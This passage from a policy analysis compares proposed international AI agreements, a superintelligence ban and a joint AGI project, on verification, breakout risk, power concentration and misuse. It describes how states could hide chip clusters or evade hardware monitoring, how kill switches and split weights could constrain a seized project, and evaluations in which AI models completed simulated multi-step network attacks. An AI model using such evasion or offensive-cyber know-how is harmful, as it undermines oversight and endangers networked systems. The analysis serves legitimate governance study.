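A project also risks leaks that a ban mostly avoids. Staff who know the newest methods may leave, and the newest weights are worth stealing. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it runs out of ideas to copy. Gan calculated the 81% from an assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring it. But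 if the real figure is close to that, a project that keeps advancing will speed up its rivals' progress unless it can keep its methods secret.

Under a ban there would be little new to copy, though a hidden project could start from weights that companies have already published.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower. Inspectors can always switch off a facility they cannot verify, and they can track new chips because so few companies make them. If the tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

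Investigators would start by searching sales records, building permits and company reports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

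Investigators can also look for the data centres themselves. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software for recognising data centres found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

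How much a small hidden cluster matters depends on the compute limit. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and also applies them to Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Hidden cluster (H100 equivalents) | What might give it away | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Size, power lines and heat | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment | 28 hours | 3 years |
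| 1,000 | Little that a hospital would not also have | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive from outside | 117 days | 320 years |

A country would have to hide tens of thousands of chips to exceed Forethought's limit within a year. It could exceed MIRI's or MAGIC's limit in under two weeks with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Forethought's rule is much easier to verify, but only because it lets everyone build far more capable models.

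A government that was trying to hide its chips would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply without the public grid. The same paper reports that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. After five years at that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 MW, which is close to the limit of what satellites reliably find. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to ban research on more efficient chips.

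A cheat could try to hide data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily inspectors could detect them there, or established that they could be large enough for frontier training. A cheat could also avoid large sites by spreading one training run across many small clusters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at this. The MIRI agreement would ban further research on it, but developers would still know the existing methods.

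All these estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Inspections and interviews

Under the MIRI agreement, any member could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. Once the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

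These inspections work better for a few large sites than for many small ones. Each country would have to accept at most 20 a year, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. The council also decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could still use satellites and spies, but it could not see inside the site.

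At declared sites, inspectors would measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat some of the owner's reported computations to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips, which, with 2025 methods, are good enough to run a finished model but not to train a large one. Military and intelligence data centres might get fewer physical visits, although a government would have good reason to put a secret project there.

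Inspections also reveal things that countries want to hide for legitimate reasons. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, a complete register of data centres would help a rival decide what to bomb. Intelsat for AGI would face the same objection, since outsiders would have to prove they were below its limit.

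Research is harder to observe than training, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics, keep track of their employers, and place auditors in former AI companies. If 30 specialists in training methods all left for an employer they would not name, the interviewers might not learn what the specialists were doing, but they would know whom to investigate.

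A small group would be much easier to miss. Scher and colleagues think perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development today, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might find a new approach. To prevent mistreatment, a researcher's own government could sit in on the interview, but few people would admit to secret government work in front of an official. Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help only those who could leave the country.

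### How much time a breach leaves

A country that openly breaks an agreement can use all its chips at once. With the computing power that Abecassis and colleagues counted in October 2025, and at the speeds in the table, the United States could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 11 days and China in about 50. In practice it would take longer, because the chips are spread across many owners and locations. One such run might also be far from enough to build superintelligence. Still, breakout time could be short under any agreement that leaves the chips intact.

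Gan works out how likely detection must be to deter a secret breach. In the example, each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, both countries race. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a cheating country's expected score is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so it gains nothing by cheating. These scores are invented, but they illustrate that detection can deter a breach even when it is far from certain.

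Monitors must detect a country that cheats before it catches up with the other, which gives them 12 months at the start of the pause. If both countries keep adding chips, a country that starts cheating after one year could catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years could do so in 5.7 months. Faster detection costs more, and in Gan's example the countries would no longer be willing to pay for it after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much.

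These dates depend on the assumption that the world's computing power doubles every six months. The MIRI agreement lets the Executive Council limit chip production, and Gan's result suggests that a halt lasting decades would need such a limit from early on. The dates also depend on a temporary lead being useful, because in the main example the cheating follower overtakes the paused leader but still doesn't reach the most advanced level of AI first.

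Supporters of a ban would probably want more than deterrence. At a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempted breaches would succeed, and Scher and colleagues think one success could kill everyone. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what the countries in the example would pay for.

### Testing the case for a research ban

The strength of Scher and colleagues' case for restricting research depends on how fast methods improve. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will match a 10²⁷ FLOP run with today's methods after ln 1,000 ÷ ln *g* years. That takes 6.3 years at the historical rate of 3 and would take 3.9 years at a rate of 6.

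The other rates in the table are also invented. The last column gives the cap needed after ten years to stop models from becoming more capable.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁷ | Cap needed after ten years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.5 times | 17 | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 1.2 times | 38 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

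Governments could lower the cap every year instead of banning research, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the cap would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP after 6.3 years, and a single H100 can do that much training in 12 days. After ten years, one H100 could reach the cap in about five hours. Inspectors who struggle to find a thousand chips could not enforce such a rule, so Scher and colleagues are probably right that a halt lasting decades needs restrictions on research.

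A short halt might not require finding single chips. After three years the cap would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s would take nearly four weeks to reach. Enforcing that cap would be difficult, but much easier than finding single chips.

The restrictions could be useful even if they worked imperfectly. Slowing progress to a factor of 1.5 a year would gain more than ten years compared with the historical rate. But a single discovery as important as the transformer would add as much progress as about five years at the slower rate.

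It is also unclear how fast methods would improve under a cap on training without a research ban. The historical rate comes from a period when researchers had more computing power to experiment with each year, so a cap alone might slow progress. But AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments could keep looking for better methods, so officials would have to control what AI systems worked on as well as what people did.

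An exclusive project faces the same problem with outsiders. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, after 6.3 years a country that stayed below Forethought's limit could build what would take 10³⁰ FLOP today. The project might be much further ahead by then, but outsiders could have models that automate AI research. The project would therefore have to lower the limit or finish its work within a few years. Unlike a ban, it would also keep producing algorithmic improvements, which would make the limit less effective if they leaked.

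### China as a founder, a late member or a rival

The MIRI agreement would make China an equal leader from the beginning, which gives China a reason to take part but would also let it veto inspections. China could join MAGIC, but American and Chinese researchers would then have to share secrets in a closed laboratory. Intelsat for AGI would invite China to join only after the founders had set it up.

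Under Forethought's plan, later members could buy up to 23% of the project. If China bought the full 23%, the founders would still have 67% of the equity, just over the two thirds of votes they need for major decisions. China therefore could not block the founders when they agreed with one another. It would also have to close its own frontier projects.

China could instead stay outside in good standing by keeping below the limit. If it refused to do so, the threat to cut it off from AI-related trade would be weaker than it looks, because China has less to lose now that the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to it. Scher and colleagues also note that China is developing its own supply chain for AI chips.

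MacAskill's plan could still end the race if China concluded that it could not beat the countries that control most of the world's chip production. The limit would let Chinese companies keep developing commercial models, so they would give up less by staying out of the race than they would under MIRI's cap. But if the Chinese government believed that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, it would take an enormous risk by relying on an American promise to respect its sovereignty.

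If the United States starts the project first and invites China later, China seems more likely to start its own, as Hadshar and Davidson warned. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on the training limit and on inspections in both countries before the project began. China would then have to accept a ban whose one exception was a project run mainly by the United States. In return, it might want a larger share of the votes or an end to restrictions on chip sales.

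### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game model to show that a common argument against a moratorium, that each state gains by racing whatever the others do, doesn't always hold. In the model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins.

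A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states get −*C*. The other two variables are the size of the frontrunner's lead and how uncertain the outcome of the race is.

Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of uncertainty. At the lower one, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) each have a 50% chance of winning and an expected score of 0.5 if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected score is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is below 0.5 if *C* is more than about 1.6, so racing against a pausing rival stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is worse than defeat by more than about 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat.

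A state has more reason to race if its rival is already racing. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18%, so it should pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. The equal states therefore both race when *C* is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. In between, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, also treat distrust as a central problem, though we can't infer *C* for either government from their view.

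Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. At *W* = 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. Credible promises to share the benefits of AI could therefore help either design by making losing less frightening. Greater uncertainty about who would win also lowers the thresholds.

Suppose the frontrunner's lead is so long that it would win 95% of the time if both states paused. Under the same assumptions, it can pause even if the laggard races. But the laggard will still race unless *C* is above about 3.9, because pausing leaves it almost no chance of winning. This supports MacAskill's claim that a joint project with a long lead could pause, but not the hope that its lead would keep rivals out.

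The model describes a short, careful pause better than a long ban. In it, pausing removes all the risk and one of the pausing states still builds superintelligence, whereas under the MIRI agreement nobody would build it, possibly for decades. The model also leaves out inspections, secret projects and third countries, and its race ends as soon as one state wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

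Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the international summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But none of these governments paused development, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

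### How often a ban can afford to fail

The choice between the designs depends partly on how likely each is to break down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled race has a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a joint project has an 80% chance of keeping rivals out. If it keeps them out, the risk is 10%. If it doesn't, the race resumes and the risk is 20% again. The joint project's total risk is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%.

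A ban lasts ten years, and each year it has a chance *b* of collapsing into the same race. If it survives, the remaining risk is 4%, because researchers have had longer to work on alignment. The ban's overall risk equals the project's 12% if the ban has an even chance of surviving all ten years. That requires (1 − *b*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *b* is about 6.7%. The ban is safer than the project only if *b* is lower than this.

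The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Risk with the project | Break-even yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6.7% |
| Project keeps rivals out with probability 0.4 | 16% | 12.9% |
| Project certainly keeps rivals out | 10% | 4.6% |
| Successful project carries a 5% risk | 8% | 2.8% |
| Successful project carries a 15% risk | 16% | 12.9% |
| Successful ban leaves a 1% risk | 12% | 8.3% |
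| Successful ban leaves an 8% risk | 12% | 4.0% |
| Ban has to last 5 years | 12% | 12.9% |
| Ban has to last 30 years | 12% | 2.3% |
| Collapse of the ban leads to a 30% risk | 12% | 3.6% |
| Collapse of the ban leads to a 15% risk | 12% | 12.2% |

The result depends most on how dangerous a successful project would be, how long the ban has to last, and what happens if it collapses, and less on the risk that remains after a successful ban. The project's chance of keeping rivals out becomes decisive if it falls far below 0.8, as it might without China. Doubling every risk in the example leaves the break-even point at 6.7%, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on which design is safer.

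A ban's yearly chance of collapse would probably rise as methods improved and chips accumulated. If it started at 2% and rose by one percentage point a year, to 11% in the tenth year, the ban would have a 51% chance of lasting all ten years, almost exactly the break-even level.

The example also treats the two designs' chances of failure as separate, although inspectors would use many of the same methods for both. If both had to last ten years and had the same yearly chance of failing, the ban would always be safer, because a successful ban leaves a 4% risk and a successful project leaves 10%. To be safer, the project has to be easier to maintain or finish sooner. If it needed only three years, it would be safer than the ten-year ban once their shared yearly chance of failure exceeded about 6.5%.

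## Power concentration: who would control the project or the ban

A careful developer with no close rival would still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Under a ban, nobody would have a superintelligence to control, but enforcing the ban would require powers that governments can abuse.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the project's governing board would probably have final authority over the rules an aligned AGI follows. If the board could also rewrite them, it would control the AGI and every later system the AGI helped build.

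If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It could give some of this power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves after AGI, how long rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project needs anything from outsiders to continue. For example, if each new generation of models required chips from a country outside the project, that country could cut off the supply. If progress were slow, competitors would catch up, and the board would control a valuable product but not the world.

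The risk of concentrated power also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No higher authority can do that to a government, but other states could threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment until it shared the model weights. A coalition would be harder to pressure, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain. A joint project therefore weakens outside checks and has to replace them with checks among its members.

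MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the value of those internal checks with a simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy wants to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four. The model is optimistic because it treats the leaders as independent. Authoritarian movements can spread from one country to another, and allies that rely on American protection might go along with a president they disliked. The voting rules also matter, because they affect how many leaders would have to cooperate.

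The note prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country, partly because of a survey of 24 countries. In the whole sample, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that moving from one ruler to representatives of a hundred million people adds much more moral diversity than then extending representation to all 8 billion. The roughly 91% of people who live outside the nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI would still be subject to its decisions, and this argument gives them little reassurance.

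Their objection to Bostrom's plan for a shareholder-owned company would be that corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power. After AGI, a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. But they accept that governments face fewer checks than companies, so putting governments in charge could make the problem worse.

### Who could outvote whom

Intelsat for AGI allocates votes by equity. Forethought gives the United States 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions, including when to start a training run, need a simple majority, so the United States could make or block them alone.

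Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits the members place on its goals and rules, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

If every share carries a vote, the United States and the other founders together have 67%, just over the 66.7% threshold. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares and one dissented, the remaining founders would have 65.1%, and the United States would have to find votes among later members. This would check its power, but only weakly if some of those members were easy to persuade.

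The check could disappear if companies bought many of the shares for sale, because companies get no votes. MacAskill does not specify whether the two thirds means two thirds of all shares or only of voting shares. If it means voting shares and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and can make every major decision alone.

The shares for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. If those shares don't vote, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points to put the United States over the threshold.

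The table shows what happens if the total excludes shares without votes. MacAskill does not work through these cases and may not have intended them.

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except 23 bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
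| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

MacAskill would let companies invest in order to raise money and make the plan more attractive to business. On this reading, every share they bought would also make the United States more powerful.

Requiring major decisions to have the support of two thirds of the founding members, as well as two thirds of the votes, would solve the problem, because the United States would then always need five other founders. MacAskill includes this condition in the table that summarises his proposal but omits it from the draft treaty at the end of the same note. In the simple model of authoritarian leaders, the omission could reduce the number who have to cooperate from six to one, which raises the chance of autocracy from 0.0064% to 20%. Real leaders are not independent, so the true difference would be smaller, but it could still be very large. The smaller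 founders would also need a rule that nobody could remove the condition without their consent, because a country with two thirds of the votes could otherwise do so.

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting power to stay fixed. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating large numbers of digital citizens. They reject one vote per country because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. They acknowledge that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. But the members would negotiate the permanent arrangement up to five years after AGI, when the country with the most control over it might have little reason to compromise.

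### Whether the safeguards would survive a seizure

Votes matter only if the host government respects them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the contractor would probably be an American company. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. To guard against this, he would put the other half of the computing power in other founding countries and rely on the shared kill switches and the divided, encrypted weights.

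A host government may be able to control the project by legal order, without sending soldiers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models it had launched days earlier, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). The government used export controls meant to protect national security (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone.

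Such an order would still be possible under a treaty, but the other founders could respond in ways that Anthropic's foreign customers could not, such as refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. Kill switches would be useful mainly as a threat, because turning off the data centres would not restore anyone's access.

Splitting the weights would help more. In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret among several holders so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

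Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number, say 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can work out the line from their points and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Requiring six of nine holders works the same way, with a curve that takes six points to determine. The secret would probably be the key that decrypts the weights, since the weights themselves are enormous.

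MacAskill would let two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, decrypt a model. The United States would need five partners to do so. The other eight could decrypt it without the United States and, if they had copies of the encrypted weights, keep running it in their own data centres. This would protect them against an order like the one of June 2026. But the United States might refuse to join on those terms, because it could veto any vote but could not stop the others from decrypting the weights.

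The encryption protects a model in storage much better than one in use. Chips need decrypted weights to run a model, and a government that controls the building can try to copy those weights. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners evade built-in monitoring. A government that had seized a data centre could look for similar flaws. It could also order the contractor's engineers to train another model.

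A kill switch might not work after a seizure, depending on its design. If the chips stop only when they receive a signal, soldiers can defeat the switch by cutting a cable. If the chips need new permission every few hours to keep running, they stop soon after the cable is cut, and whoever seized them has to modify or replace them. However, a network failure or one uncooperative founder could then halt the project, by accident or as blackmail.

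MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept switches that its allies could use on American data centres. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, and half were in the United States, the allies could destroy only the other half. The United States could then run only half as many copies of a finished model. Losing half the chips would also set training back by about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress, at the historical rate of a factor of 3 a year.

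A refusal to supply chipmaking equipment would also work slowly, because it affects future chips, not those already in the data centres. All these safeguards are therefore strongest if AI progress is gradual. If AGI became superintelligence within months, the government that seized it might no longer need its allies by the time their sanctions began to hurt. The project is also most likely to become a world government in that scenario.

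Someone inside the project could also seize it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's geopolitics staff to prepare a response to internal power grabs. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI proposes rules to stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the AI were successfully trained this way, it would refuse to help a president or project director who took over the data centres. Someone with the weights, enough chips and cooperative engineers could retrain it, but that would give the other founders time to use their kill switches.

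### Who would run a ban

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would be the first two members of the Executive Council. They would appoint the head of the technical body, could veto its decisions, and could amend the agreement without the consent of the other member countries. Countries outside the council could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no votes. Intelsat for AGI would give America's eight fellow founders at least some votes.

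Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They also think any workable agreement would have to reflect the power the two countries already have over AI. They think the council might add other states with significant influence, and could let some countries join its debates without voting rights.

Because the council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China could relax its own limits or punish the other without the other's agreement. Other countries would have much less protection. The United States and China could order Brazil to admit inspectors to a suspected data centre, but the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada. Scher and colleagues admit that lighter monitoring of sensitive military and intelligence sites could also seem unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

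The council might also gain control over other countries' chips. Scher and colleagues' list of verification methods includes remote switches that would let the council disable chips if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. Because every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would be in a monitored facility, such switches could turn off most of a country's AI. The council would be supposed to use them only when verification failed, but it would also oversee the body that decided whether verification had failed. A country whose hospitals and tax offices depended on AI would be easy to threaten. The kill switches in Intelsat for AGI would affect only the project's own data centres.

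Surveillance of researchers could also grow. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could extend it to people who design and make chips, though they think watching the companies would be cheaper. The most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

The law would give officials a lot of discretion. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover things like spellcheckers, but they fear that a narrow definition would encourage researchers to work around it. The technical body could extend the research ban to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against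 humanity.

An authoritarian government could use such a law against a dissident by accusing them of banned research. Independent courts would make this harder, but even in the United States it is unclear how far the government may go. Under American law, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, discovers it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

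A ban could also preserve the present ranking of countries. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly as a bargain that let nuclear states keep their weapons while other countries got access to nuclear power. The MIRI agreement would be more equal, since the United States and China could not build superintelligence either. But companies that already had the best general-purpose models could keep using them, and nobody else could train a model to match. The middle powers behind the bridge-powers blueprint would have to abandon their plan to catch up. Some of them might still prefer this to an open race, in which they could fall further behind.

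### MIRI's answer

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, the one to ten people in control might gain military and economic power that nobody could challenge. A ban would prevent this and give governments time to develop better institutions.

They also point out that many of the powers already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Scher and colleagues would reduce the danger of new powers by defining them narrowly, dividing control among several countries and making their use transparent.

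*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that banning one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. It adds that a ban today would not have to be very invasive, because cutting-edge AI requires a huge number of specialised chips.

This is convincing for large data centres, which belong to a small number of companies and governments, but less so for the research ban, which concerns what people study and publish. It would also become less convincing if algorithms kept improving, since a ban that at first covered a few hundred companies could eventually lead to searches of people's homes.

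Like a ban, a joint project would take AGI out of the hands of a few executives, so their comparison with the present course doesn't count against it either. To argue against Intelsat for AGI, they would have to show that it still left too few people in control. The draft treaty's voting rules give them some support, because one government might be able to make every decision.

### What there is to seize and what there is to police

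A government could seize more from a joint project than it could under a ban. The project's data centres would contain the most capable AI in the world, and a government that captured them might never have to share power again. Under a ban, a government could expel the inspectors and take over the chips on its territory, which would already be in large monitored facilities. But it would still have to build a superintelligence, starting from existing models, so other countries would have some time to stop it.

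A ban would require more policing than a joint project. The MIRI agreement would cover sets of chips worth as little as half a million dollars, as well as the work of individual researchers. The project MacAskill proposes in "Intelsat for AGI" would need to monitor outsiders only for training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's cap. It would gradually lose this advantage if it had to lower its limit as algorithms improved.

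MAGIC would have both problems, because it combines a cap as low as MIRI's with a central laboratory. At first the laboratory's models would be no more capable than existing ones, so there would be little reason to seize it. The incentive to seize it would grow once the consortium had proved that it could safely build more capable models.

The possible harms also differ in how easily people could undo them. Officials who abused a ban would still depend on soldiers, police and taxpayers, who might refuse to cooperate, while a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not depend on anyone. But a ban could last for decades and give many governments a chance to misuse it.

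Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of a ban carries a 0.5% chance of helping some government become a lasting dictatorship. Over 30 years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 14%. If the joint project has a 5% chance of producing a permanent world dictatorship, the ban is better on this count only if a world dictatorship would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a national one. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher, since there would be nowhere to escape to. At a ratio of 10, the project would be better only if its risk were below 1.4%.

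## Misuse: what dangerous capabilities each design leaves in the world

People can misuse an AI model even if its developers aligned it well and no government has seized it. Under a ban, criminals and terrorists could still use existing models, but nobody could legally train more capable general-purpose ones. An exclusive joint project would build more capable models, keep them in one place and ration access to them. To be safer than a ban in this respect, the project would have to keep those models away from people who would misuse them, and use the models to protect the public.

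### Existing models beside the limits

Each design's effect on misuse depends first on its training limit. The table compares five existing models with the limits in the MIRI agreement and Intelsat for AGI. The figures for the two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, come from Scher and colleagues. Those for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are rough outside estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's limit (10²⁴) | Share of Forethought's limit (10²⁷) |
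|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50% |

All five exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also MAGIC's suggested cap, so nobody could legally repeat those training runs. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they did not expect models trained with less compute to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and because it left some margin for better algorithms.

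All five are well within Forethought's limit. A company outside the joint project could train a model with nearly twice Grok 4's compute without permission, so Intelsat for AGI would do almost nothing about the misuse of current models. Governments would need other rules for that, such as compulsory safety tests or restrictions on publishing weights. The project could lower its limit, but companies would then lose some of the commercial freedom that makes the plan acceptable to them.

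Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would check members' models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP for the ability to automate AI research, but not for the ability to break into a hospital's computers or help make a pathogen. The project could refuse to approve a model on those grounds, but adding both abilities to the treaty's checks would be a simple improvement.

### What existing models can do

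The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before.

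The test networks were easier targets than many real ones. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

The security company Irregular used a more realistic test, in which models attack current commercial software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% and 15%. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI made this rating itself, but Irregular's results also show a large improvement.

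AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in summer 2026 that two leading models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 still stalled after about step 11 of the 32-step attack, and AISI warns that the gap may differ for the large improvements that closed models made in April.

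Published models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although the DeepSeek model did worse on this test.

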